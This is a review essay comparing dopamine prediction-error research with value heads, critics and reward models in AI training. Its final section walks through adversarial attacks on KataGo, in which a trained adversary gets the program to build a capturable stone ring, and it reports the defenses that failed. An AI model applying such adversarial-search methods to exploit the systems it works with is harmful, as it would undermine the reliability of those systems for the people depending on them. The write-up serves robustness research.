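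In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the mice treated odors A and C as partly interchangeable. If so, announced water would preserve a general link between odors and water, while unannounced water would weaken it. The mice learned about odor C quickly, which supports this explanation, but ANCCR didn't include such generalization before Qian's experiment.

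Their new experiments are harder for the other side to explain. Mice learned that tones A and B each led to sugar half the time. Some mice then heard only tone A, which no longer led to sugar. Others heard both tones, but only tone B still led to sugar. Both groups stopped responding to tone A. After a period when neither tone led to sugar, the researchers restored the original rule. Mice that had heard only tone A relearned it within a few trials. Those that had kept getting sugar after tone B relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never did.

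In ANCCR, a mouse updates its backward memory only when a reward arrives, so hearing tone A without sugar leaves that memory intact, while getting sugar without tone A erodes it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine as sugar arrived after tone B, the memory of tone A survived and the mice quickly relearned its link to sugar.

In some temporal difference models, relearning is fast because the mouse infers a change of context and keeps the old memory for later. To test this, the researchers let other mice stop responding to tone A, then gave them sugar after tone B on later days. The old memory should have been safe by then, but these mice also relearned tone A slowly. The type of network that Qian and colleagues used didn't reproduce the difference between the first two groups either.

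Most of this exchange has been between Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, which developed ANCCR, and Naoshige Uchida's at Harvard. Each has found a result that the other's existing model didn't predict.

### A circuit that subtracts

Uchida's group has also looked for the circuit that would calculate the error. To produce δ, dopamine neurons have to compare the value of the present moment with the value of the moment before. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) trace this comparison to a pathway that starts with neurons in the nucleus accumbens that carry the D1 dopamine receptor.

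They first replaced reward with stimulation of dopamine fibers, so mice smelled an odor and then got a burst of dopamine in one small area. The D1 neurons gradually began responding to the odor and kept responding while the burst was still due, as a value estimate should. The dopamine neurons' activity came to rise at the odor and dip when the burst did not arrive, but these responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water.

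The researchers then activated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. If the pathway calculates a temporal difference, dopamine should follow changes in D1 activity rather than its level. Dopamine rose when steady stimulation began and dipped when it ended. When stimulation climbed slowly and stopped suddenly, dopamine rose a little and then fell sharply. During steady stimulation, dopamine settled slightly below its usual level. This also fits the theory, because if value stays at V and no reward comes, the error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1.

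Campbell and colleagues used the size of this effect to estimate γ at 0.53 per second, meaning a reward loses almost half its value with each second of delay. In ordinary training with water, silencing the same part of the nucleus accumbens made dopamine neurons respond more to predicted water and less to the odor that predicted it. This suggests the area supplies part of the prediction in natural learning too.

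This is strong evidence that the brain can perform the subtraction in the formula for δ, but weaker evidence about how it learns what to subtract. Learning by looking back from rewards could also shape the activity of the D1 neurons, and the pathway would still signal changes in that activity. ANCCR would then need revising, since it doesn't calculate dopamine signals this way, but its claim about when animals update their memories could still be correct.

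### Fewer rewards, more learning from each

In most models of this kind, an animal learns more from 50 pairings of a tone and sugar than from 6. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that the number of pairings in a fixed period hardly affected how much mice learned. They varied only the wait between trials and counted how many pairings the mice needed to start licking at the tone.

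| Wait between trials | Pairings needed | Pairings × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 17 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 9 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

For waits of 30 seconds to 10 minutes between trials, mice needed about a tenth as many pairings to learn when the wait was ten times longer, so learning took about an hour and a half in every case. With an hour between trials, they needed even fewer pairings, but the reduction was not proportional to the longer wait. Dopamine's response to the tone followed the same proportional rule, appearing after 36 pairings with one-minute waits and after 3.6 with ten-minute waits.

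Control experiments ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with one-minute waits and only six trials a day still learned slowly, so the benefit of longer waits didn't come from having few trials per day. Leaving mice in the apparatus for an extra 55 minutes didn't help either. Playing other tones during ten-minute waits didn't slow learning. Learning speed depended on the time between rewards, not the time between tones. When only half the tones led to sugar, the time between rewards doubled and mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of about 90.

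ANCCR predicts this because of how it uses Bayes' rule. In the model, the mouse updates the backward probability only at rewards, but continuously updates its estimates of how common rewards and tones are. The calculation makes sense only if all these estimates cover the same stretch of the past. Suppose that stretch is 6,000 seconds. With a reward every minute, it contains 100 rewards, so each should shift the backward probability about 1% of the way toward what just happened. With a reward every ten minutes, it contains 10, so each should shift it about 10% of the way. The shift can't keep growing as rewards get further apart, because a single reward can't move the estimate more than 100% of the way.

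Standard temporal difference learning has no such rule, since the learning rate α is a free setting. With α fixed, mice should need roughly the same number of pairings however long they wait, so longer waits should make learning take far more total time. The researchers tested a version in which longer waits speed up learning somewhat, but it still needed more total time as the waits grew. When they added ANCCR's rule to it by hand, it came much closer to the mice's behavior. A temporal difference learner could therefore work roughly like this, but the theory doesn't explain why it should.

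In the same experiments, the dopamine dip for missing sugar appeared later than simple temporal difference models predict. When sugar followed the tone half the time, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip took about 107. In those models, if the tone had acquired value, missing sugar should have caused a dip at about the same point. Burke and colleagues accept that a model in which animals learn the timing of the reward later might fit.

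### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Most of these experiments measured the combined activity of many neurons or the dopamine they released together. This gives one number at each moment, even if the neurons are doing different things.

In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons differ in how optimistic their reward predictions are. They took the idea from distributional reinforcement learning, an AI method that learns the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. Suppose a cue leads to either 1 or 9 drops of water, with equal chances. A predictor that adjusts equally to rewards above and below its prediction settles at 5. One that takes steps three times as large when the reward is above its prediction settles at 7, where an upward step of 3 × 2 balances a downward step of 6. One that takes steps three times as large when the reward is below its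 prediction settles at 3. If 6 drops arrive, the predictors at 3 and 5 have positive errors and the one at 7 has a negative error. If the cue always led to 5 drops, all three would settle at 5, so the spread among them reflects how uncertain the reward is.

Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from mice that got water in seven different amounts. Each neuron had its own turning point, the amount at which its response changed from a dip to a rise. Neurons with higher turning points also reacted more strongly to good surprises relative to bad ones, as the theory requires. The researchers could use the neurons' responses to reconstruct roughly how often each amount had occurred.

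Heiko Schütt and colleagues offered another explanation for this variety in 2024. They argued that neurons would show similar differences if they divided up the range of likely rewards efficiently, as neurons in the visual system do with brightness. Under either explanation, a group of dopamine neurons carries more information than a single average would.

Two papers from 2025 extended the idea to time. A neuron that halves the value of a reward for every second of delay can't distinguish one drop of water in one second from two drops in two seconds, since both are worth 0.5. A neuron that discounts by only 10% a second values them at 0.9 and 1.62, so the two neurons together can separate amount from delay. Paul Masset and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice discount at different rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task was related to its rate in another. Margarida Sousa and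 colleagues found that the neurons varied in both discounting and sensitivity to amount. From less than half a second of activity after a cue, they could reconstruct a map of how much reward was likely and when, and the predicted times were related to when the mice began to anticipate the water.

Campbell and colleagues compare their estimate of γ with those from these two projects. Masset's estimate was 0.56 per second, close to Campbell's, while Sousa's was about 0.9. If discounting varies from neuron to neuron, a single estimate of γ depends partly on which neurons the researchers sampled.

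### Errors about more than the amount of reward

These neurons still all predict the same quantity, reward. Some dopamine neurons also respond to an animal's speed, position or recent successes, which seems to conflict with a prediction error. In 2024 Rachel Lee and colleagues proposed that each neuron calculates an error from only the part of the situation it has information about. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze, and its progress raises the expected reward by 0.2 while a misleading sign lowers it by 0.1. One neuron would signal +0.2 and another −0.1, and the sum would be the ordinary error, +0.1. Neurons should then differ while the mouse is running but respond alike when the reward arrives, which is what earlier recordings had shown. On this account, neurons can vary and still be compatible with a single value, because the parts add up to it.

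Errors about a reward's identity are harder to fit into a single value. Dudhabhate and Costa describe experiments in which dopamine neurons responded when one reward unexpectedly replaced another of similar value. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) found that the pattern of firing across a small group of these neurons in rats showed which event the animal had mispredicted. The group's average firing didn't contain this information. The researchers also found signs of this information in scans of the human midbrain.

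Behavior in Burke's experiments hints at the same thing. Some mice got unannounced chocolate milk during their ten-minute waits for sugar. They should have needed about 27 pairings to learn about the tone if the brain counted all rewards together, and about 8.5 if it counted each kind separately. They needed 12, which suggests that mice mostly keep separate counts for different rewards.

Dopamine also affects learning in which nothing has any value yet. In one kind of experiment, rats first learn that a tone comes before a light, with no reward involved, and then that the light leads to food. When they hear the tone again, they look for food. They can't have learned a value for the tone in the first stage, because the light had no value then. But suppressing dopamine neurons as the tone ended and the light came on prevented this learning. Dudhabhate and Costa count such results among the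 strongest challenges to the usual theory.

They also suggest another reading of the blocking experiment. Steinberg's rats may have learned that the visual cue meant sugar, rather than that the cue was good. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) tested this by stimulating dopamine neurons while rats learned various associations. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, whether a reward or another neutral cue, but the cues didn't acquire value of their own. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, reached a similar conclusion by presenting a cue just after a reward. Rats normally learn both to link the cue to that particular reward and to treat it as a sign of the reward's absence. Suppressing dopamine neurons as the cue followed the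 reward abolished both kinds of learning.

Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new but meaningless stimuli also cause dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, and that the response fades as the stimuli become familiar. Animals are slower to learn that a stimulus predicts something if they are already familiar with it. Changing the dopamine response while the mice were getting used to a stimulus made this later learning faster or slower.

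Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly its habits predicted that action. Dopamine there may therefore not concern reward at all. Suppose a mouse turns left at a high-pitched sound, and its habit predicted this with a strength of 0.3. The error is 0.7, and the habit grows stronger whether or not the turn earns water. Once the habit is well established, the error disappears. The researchers found that this signal couldn't teach mice which turn was rewarded. Mice first had to learn that from reward prediction errors elsewhere in the striatum, and the action signal then stabilized the habit.

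### What an AI critic could borrow

Qian's and Campbell's experiments are the best evidence for a critic that outputs a single number. In both, differences in one value estimate explain most of the dopamine response. Qian and colleagues also point out that the expected temporal difference error equals the advantage used in methods like PPO. Subtracting the value of the current situation removes the reward that was likely to come anyway. A language model that already passes a task 90% of the time therefore gets little credit for passing again. Similarly, odor A caused less dopamine release when water was likely to come without the odor.

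However, these tasks had only one kind of reward. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine mostly looks like a simple temporal difference error in tasks that a simple temporal difference learner could solve. Animals in such tasks have little use for separate predictions, so we can't infer from the results that one number would be enough in a more varied environment.

Dabney's optimistic and pessimistic neurons support a critic that predicts a range of outcomes. Such a critic could be useful when rewards come from a reward model. An unfinished answer that will certainly score 2 has the same average as one that is equally likely to score 0 or 4, but a developer might want to treat them differently. Predicting a range adds nothing if the reward is pass or fail, because the probability of passing already determines the whole distribution. A wide range shows that rewards varied in training,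 not that the situation is unfamiliar, and a critic can wrongly predict a narrow range for a case it has never encountered.

Stalnaker's results and the learning without reward support a bigger change, which is to have the critic predict several things. A critic for a coding agent might separately predict whether the program will pass its tests, how long it will be and whether it will delete any files. These predictions would keep information that is lost in a single forecast of 0.6. Lee's results don't support this change, since each neuron carries part of one error.

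ANCCR and Burke's rule mainly concern how an animal learns, not how many numbers it predicts. A developer could train a value head with larger steps when rewards are rare, but it would still output a single forecast, and the larger steps would make it more sensitive to noise in each reward. Action prediction errors strengthen a habit without estimating its value, so they apply to the part of a system that chooses actions.

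All of these findings can inform how to build or train a value head, or the policy it helps train, but we can learn little about reward models from them. Even a critic with a hundred outputs would learn to predict the reward model's scores, including the wrong ones.

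## Do learned values keep up when needs and surroundings change?

A cached value stays out of date until an animal experiences the outcome again, and a rat that is dangerously short of salt can't safely wait until it happens to taste some. Whether its values change in time depends largely on whether it stored how good the outcome was or what the outcome was.

### Spoiling the reward

The standard test is outcome devaluation, which *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then make the food undesirable, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by teaching it to associate the food with illness. They then let the rat press the lever again but give it no food, so it can't learn the food's new value by tasting it after a press. The rat will press less only if it connects the lever with the food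 and the food with its new, lower value.

Moderately trained rats immediately press a lever less when its reward is devalued, but after long training they often press as much as before, an effect that *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits to Christopher Adams. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports the same pattern in mice. Only the briefly trained mice pressed less, and only on the lever for the devalued reward.

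The usual explanation is that an animal first acts on inferred values and later acts from habit. The habit might rest on a cached value that the animal hasn't updated. But a stored tendency to press, like those Hayden and Niv describe, would persist in the same way, so this test can't distinguish the two.

Whether behavior keeps up with changing needs can also depend on how reliably a signal predicts reward, not just on the amount of training. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, gave rats two levers, each of which delivered sugar pellets only during its own combination of light and sound. The researchers then made the pellets repulsive to half of the rats. In a test without pellets, those rats still pressed the correct lever for each signal about as often as the others did. Once pellets started arriving again, they pressed less and ate fewer of the pellets they earned.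 In a second experiment, one signal led to pellets only half the times it appeared. Rats that disliked the pellets now pressed less during the unreliable signal, but pressed as usual during the reliable one. If this holds more widely, stable surroundings encourage the kind of behavior that adapts worst when something changes.

Turner and Balleine warn that a rat's failure to adjust is weak evidence of a habit, because a confused rat would also fail to adjust. The warning applies to people too. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that after three days of training, but not after one, people kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten to excess. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) count three failed attempts to replicate this result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments in which longer training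 didn't make people less flexible.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many apparently habitual participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They therefore replaced food with money and devalued one outcome by making participants lose money when they earned it. Among 107 people, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most people adjusted. Those who didn't were more likely to have not understood that the outcome now cost them money.

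People form habits, but they can usually correct them if they have time. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people with more practice leaned further toward their old responses when they answered within about half a second to a second. At 2.5 to 3 seconds, this effect of practice had largely disappeared. People in this experiment adapted less well when they responded quickly, whereas Sutskever credits quick evaluations with keeping people on course in unfamiliar circumstances.

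### A repulsive lever becomes attractive

Quick learned responses don't always lag behind changing needs. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with levers that came out of the wall along with a sound. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

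After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, which none of the rats had experienced before. The next day the salt lever came out again, but no salt followed. The first time it appeared that day, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. The sugar lever became no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the third lever. In a later test, after their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

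While the lever was out, and before they had tasted any salt in their new condition, more than 80% of the rats also made the facial expressions that Berridge uses to measure liking. The change therefore affected both how strongly the lever attracted the rats and the pleasure they seemed to anticipate. The sample was small, at twelve rats, but nearly all of them changed immediately.

Sodium deficiency changes how rewarding salt is, as well as how much reward is predicted. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the activity of rats' dopamine neurons fell below its usual level when the animals tasted salt under normal conditions. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did.

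### Why one cached value isn't enough

Suppose training leaves the salt lever with a cached value of −1. This number doesn't indicate whether the bad outcome was salt, an electric shock or a loud noise, so a salt deficiency gives the rat no basis for revising it. When the lever appears and nothing follows, the prediction error moves the value toward 0 but can't make it positive. Even if salt did arrive and was now worth +1, a rat with a learning rate of 0.1 would need seven tastes to raise the lever's value above zero, whereas the real rats needed none.

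Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, show that a small change to temporal difference learning solves this problem. Their learner keeps a separate value for each kind of reward, such as salt or sugar, and corrects each with its own error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

When the animal has to act, it combines these values according to its present needs:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

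Here rᵢ is the amount of reward i received, Vᵢ is the amount expected, and the weight mᵢ is how much the animal currently wants that reward. In the example below, the salt weight is −1 for a rat with enough salt and +1 for a rat that lacks it, while the sugar weight is always +1.

| | Salt lever | Sugar lever |
|---|---|---|
| Expected salt | 1 | 0 |
| Expected sugar | 0 | 1 |
| Value with enough salt | −1 | +1 |
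| Value when short of salt | +1 | +1 |

The expectations in the first two rows stay the same. Only a weight changes, so the value of the salt lever changes immediately. As long as needs stay constant, the weighted sum equals the single value that ordinary temporal difference learning would reach. If needs never change during an experiment, researchers therefore can't tell from behavior alone which kind of learner an animal is.

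An animal could get the same flexibility from a method called the successor representation, which requires more detailed knowledge. It stores how often each situation is likely to follow from every other one, and can combine this information with any set of rewards. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, it did about as well as the reward-bases learner, but it had to store 1,296 numbers (36 × 36) rather than 108 (36 × 3). The reward-bases learner stores less because the rewards that matter are fixed in advance, so it would not have the same flexibility for a need without its own set of values. Millidge and colleagues assume that salt is important enough for evolution to have given animals a built-in salt value, and their simulation reproduces the rats' behavior only because of this assumption.

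### Do dopamine neurons distinguish between rewards?

If the brain works this way, some dopamine neurons should respond more to errors about one reward than to errors about another. Millidge and colleagues found only one published experiment that could test this for cues predicting different types of reward. It recorded 19 neurons in one monkey that saw pictures predicting different amounts of juice or banana. Seven neurons responded according to the kind of reward as well as its value. When the researchers shuffled the juice and banana labels 1,000 times, no shuffle produced as many as seven such neurons.

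One of these neurons fired below its resting rate when the monkey saw the picture for the largest portion of banana, its second-favorite reward. This makes sense if the neuron tracks fluids, since banana provides less fluid than the monkey could expect on average. Most neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards, but Millidge and colleagues showed in simulations that a network can still learn separate values from such mixed signals. Nineteen neurons from one animal can't establish the theory, but the result fits Burke's evidence that mice largely keep separate counts for sugar and chocolate milk.

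Another experiment measured dopamine release in rats that had eaten their fill of either food or sugar. On the first trial afterward, the lever for the reward they no longer wanted triggered a smaller dopamine response, even though they hadn't yet earned that reward while full. Unlike a single cached value, reward bases can reproduce this drop, although Millidge and colleagues fitted the weights to the data.

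The researchers had to let need influence learning as well as choice to fit these dopamine responses. In their model, a hungry animal learns more from food than a full one. This fits an experiment in which fish later preferred a stimulus they had first encountered while hungry. It also limits the theory's flexibility, because an animal may learn little about something it doesn't need until later. The salt rats had plenty of salt during training and still learned enough, so learning can't depend entirely on current need.

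### Why thirsty rats had to learn by experience

In another experiment, rats failed to make a similar adjustment. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favored the lever.

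Robinson and Berridge think the difference is that their lever was a cue rather than a means of getting something. In their account, a bodily state can immediately make a cue attractive, but deciding to act for a reward relies on memories of how good it was. Their mathematics comes from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which a factor κ for the animal's current state changes a cue's learned value. In a simple additive version, a value of −1 becomes positive once the logarithm of κ exceeds 1. However, the same κ can't apply to every cue, or the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats must have remembered that the other lever meant a salty taste.

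Byrnes also thinks the rats predicted a salty taste, but he explains the thirsty rats differently. In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* (2024), he proposes that the salt-deprived rats still predicted the same taste, but their innate circuits now detected a lack of salt and overrode the learned guess that the lever was bad. The thirsty rats' innate circuits favored water, and the rats had learned that the lever led to sugar water, but in his account that knowledge never reached those circuits.

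Byrnes suspects that timing explains this. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, after eight seconds, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap before they could drink. In his model, predictions of specific bodily reactions fade over a few seconds or a few steps, while the general sense that a plan is good can extend much further. For example, someone may fix the spelling in a job application because they hope to impress a romantic interest, but their heart doesn't race as they do it.

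Balleine's own observations support this. Rats that had trained while hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever often, but rarely opened the flap to get the food. Only the act closest to eating adjusted to their needs. The rats had to learn both actions, so the difference between cues and actions doesn't easily explain the result. The smell of food near the flap might account for some of it, but a later experiment designed to examine the effect also found that experience mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

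After eating watermelon one afternoon in Sicily, Dickinson drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. His body had learned to reject watermelon, but this didn't affect his plan until the fruit was in front of him.

Robinson and Berridge, Millidge and colleagues, and Byrnes use different terms, but their explanations all require that the salt rats stored what the lever led to, not just how bad it was.

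### How inferred values could train cached ones

An animal that can work out the value of something new would benefit from storing the result, so that it doesn't have to repeat the reasoning. A dual-process model from 2026 proposes that dopamine does the storing, and uses this idea to explain why dopamine often rises steadily as a rat runs toward a reward it expects. The rise has long been puzzling because if the rat has already learned the value of every point along the way, there should be no prediction errors and so no rise.

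In the model, one system slowly learns cached values, V_TD, and another infers values, V_MB, from a map of the surroundings. The prediction error combines them unevenly:

δ = r + γ[kV_MB(s′) + (1 − k)V_TD(s′)] − V_TD(s)

The inferred value helps set the target, which should be the best available estimate of future reward. It doesn't enter the prediction, V_TD(s), because that is the cached value that needs correcting. The setting k, between 0 and 1, controls how much the target relies on inference.

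Suppose a rat has just discovered a reward worth 1 at the end of a corridor. Its cached values in the corridor are still 0, but it can infer that each point is worth 0.8 times as much as the next. With γ at 0.8 and k at 0.5, the error is 0.20 as the rat moves from four steps away to three, 0.26 on the next step and 0.32 on the one after that. These rising errors form a ramp, and each one increases a cached value. Once the cached values match the inferred ones, the errors are zero. If the prediction also included the inferred value, the errors in the corridor would be zero from the start, and the map would not update the cached values there. In simulations, this alternative learned more slowly than ordinary temporal difference learning, while the proposed version learned faster than both.

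The model also reproduces several earlier recordings. Guru and colleagues found in 2020 that dopamine ramps appeared within a few runs in a new place, faded over weeks of training and returned when the large and small rewards switched locations. In a maze with several routes to each goal, Krausz and colleagues found that getting a reward made the next ramp higher, even if the rat returned by a different route. A learner that updated only the values of the places it had just passed through couldn't do this. When experimenters suddenly moved mice forward in a virtual corridor, dopamine jumped, as expected if dopamine signals a change in value.

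All of these recordings existed before the model, so they show that it can explain ramps but don't test a new prediction. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that ordinary temporal difference learning also produces ramps if value rises steeply enough near the goal. The model assumes that the animal already knows the distances between places, and it doesn't explain how the brain infers values. The simulations also fix k at 0.5 instead of letting it depend on which system is more reliable. The proposed route from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons exists, but nobody has shown that it carries inferred values. The model predicts that silencing this route would abolish the ramps and slow the learning of cached values.

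These simulations mainly concern changes in surroundings, such as a reward that moves or disappears. They don't include an animal whose needs change. A hungry animal could presumably infer a higher value for food and pass this on to its cached values, but after it had eaten, those values would be out of date again. Passing on inferred values also speeds up learning only if the inferences are accurate, because an animal with a mistaken map would cache the wrong values and act on them out of habit.

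### A prediction error that never shrinks

So far the cached values have been out of date but correctable. In 2004 David Redish proposed that addictive drugs disable the correction itself. Drugs such as cocaine increase dopamine directly, and Redish suggested that learning can't cancel this extra signal. In simplified form, the error becomes

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

where D is the dopamine that the drug adds. Suppose taking the drug is worth 1, nothing follows it, D is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the drug were just a bigger reward, its value would settle at 1.5 and the error would disappear. In Redish's formula, the error never falls below 0.5. Once the value has reached 1, each use adds another 0.05, so 100 more uses raise it to 6. Given enough uses, the drug would become more valuable than anything else.

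Steinberg's rats make the mechanism plausible, because artificial dopamine restored learning about a fully predicted reward and slowed unlearning. But Redish's formula also implies that drugs can't produce blocking, since even a fully predicted dose causes a positive error. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in rats and found blocking anyway. In 2010 Katherine Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave the same large dose of cocaine, then reduced the dose on one. The formula implies that the value of both levers should keep growing, but the rats came to prefer the lever that still gave the large dose. Nicotine may be different for some animals, since Jaffe and colleagues reported in 2014 no blocking in rats that responded strongly for it.

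These experiments suggest that a drug's learned value can fall, at least for cocaine in rats. Drug seeking can still become inflexible, though the evidence is mixed. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, rats with extended training kept pressing for alcohol after they had learned to associate it with illness. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less after drinking their fill of alcohol. The two experiments devalued alcohol in different ways, which may explain the disagreement.

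Robinson and Berridge offer another explanation for craving. They argue that if a change in the brain's state can make a disgusting cue attractive, a similar change could make the cue for a pleasant drug overwhelming, whatever value the person had learned. That person could then relapse after years without the drug even if the stored value had not kept growing. This is an extrapolation, since their rats lacked salt and took no addictive drugs. Still, it suggests that adjusting quickly to needs can also do harm, and the rats did nibble eagerly at a metal lever that gave them nothing.

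### When the surroundings change faster than the drives

Some failures begin with an innate response rather than learning. Niko Tinbergen found that newly hatched herring gulls peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of their parent's head. In Australia, male jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose color and dimpled surface resemble those of a very large female. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. The beetle's response was reliable as long as only female beetles looked like that. Better learning wouldn't help if the response itself counts as the reward.

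Appetite can fail for both reasons. In 1983 Harvey Weingarten gave hungry rats food after a signal. When he later played the signal while the rats had plenty to eat, they started another meal. What they had learned while hungry still influenced them when they were full, so the reweighting that worked so well for salt was at best incomplete here.

How much people eat also depends on the food itself. In a 2019 study, Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a research ward and eat as much as they wanted, spending two weeks on ultra-processed food and two weeks on minimally processed food. The meals offered had similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fiber. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained weight, although they rated the two diets about equally pleasant. Reweighting values by need helps only if the signal of need is accurate, and here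 the body's fullness signals came too late or were too weak for the ultra-processed food.

### A reward model with fixed weights

A trained reward model is in some ways less adaptable than a rat with a single cached value, because nothing corrects the model until someone retrains it, even as the aims and circumstances of the people whose preferences it learned change. If raters preferred answers that recommended a popular program, the reward model may still favor those answers after researchers find a serious security flaw in the program.

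One advantage of a reward model over a cached value is that its input includes the user's request. If a user asks for a two-line answer, the model can score a short answer higher than it otherwise would, without any change to its parameters. This resembles what the rats did when they lacked salt, but it may depend on training, much as the thirsty rats preferred sugar water only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Because a reward model has no innate circuit to supply the right response the first time, it may respond properly to a user's need only if its training comparisons included people with similar needs, or if the language model it was built on already knew enough about them.

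Many needs also never appear in the request. A beginner and an expert may ask the same question in the same words, and a user who wanted detailed explanations in the first week of a project may find them tiresome by the tenth. The reward model then gives the same answer the same score for both people, or in both weeks. The scores could differ only if the model's input described the user's situation and the model had learned how that situation affects which answer is better.

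## How value estimates inside AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations

Rewards can correct a value head's mistakes only in situations that come up in training. The board game Go is useful for studying what happens in other situations because the rules determine who won, so the reward is never in doubt. If a Go program misjudges its chances, the error is in its value estimate.

### A ring of stones that beat a superhuman program

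KataGo, a freely available program, plays Go far better than the best human players. Its network has a policy head, which proposes moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. Both learned from games that KataGo played against itself. Before each move, KataGo uses both heads to search through possible continuations.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had to win through ordinary play. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which a simple rule then prevented. The researchers then trained a stronger adversary that gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captures it. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs.

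| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games played | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo's value estimate gave almost no warning of these losses. For most of a typical lost game, it put KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's own estimate was less confident and changed much more slowly.

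More search helped only a little. KataGo still lost most games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end home hardware. This is probably because the search uses the same value head to judge the positions it reaches, so it repeats the value head's original mistake unless it gets as far as the capture. Working out consequences therefore offers only limited protection when the reasoning ends in a cached estimate.

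The weakness extends beyond one copy of KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start.

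Even a novice can learn to protect the ring, but that doesn't establish that human judgment is more robust, because nobody can freeze a human player and train against that person for thousands of games. The adversary found these positions by searching for them, so the result combines unfamiliar inputs with heavy optimization pressure, which people rarely face together.

### Why the defenses failed

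In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way, which let the value head learn from the results. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a version that searched just 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

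Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense after KataGo had trained with it for longer. They also tested two other defenses. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each system.

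| Defended system | Positions searched per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, end of 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks also used rings, but varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human player. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network learned a local method of judging whether a group was safe, and that this method failed on large groups. The vision transformer also lost, which suggests that the network design isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays its equal may never need to learn about such rings.

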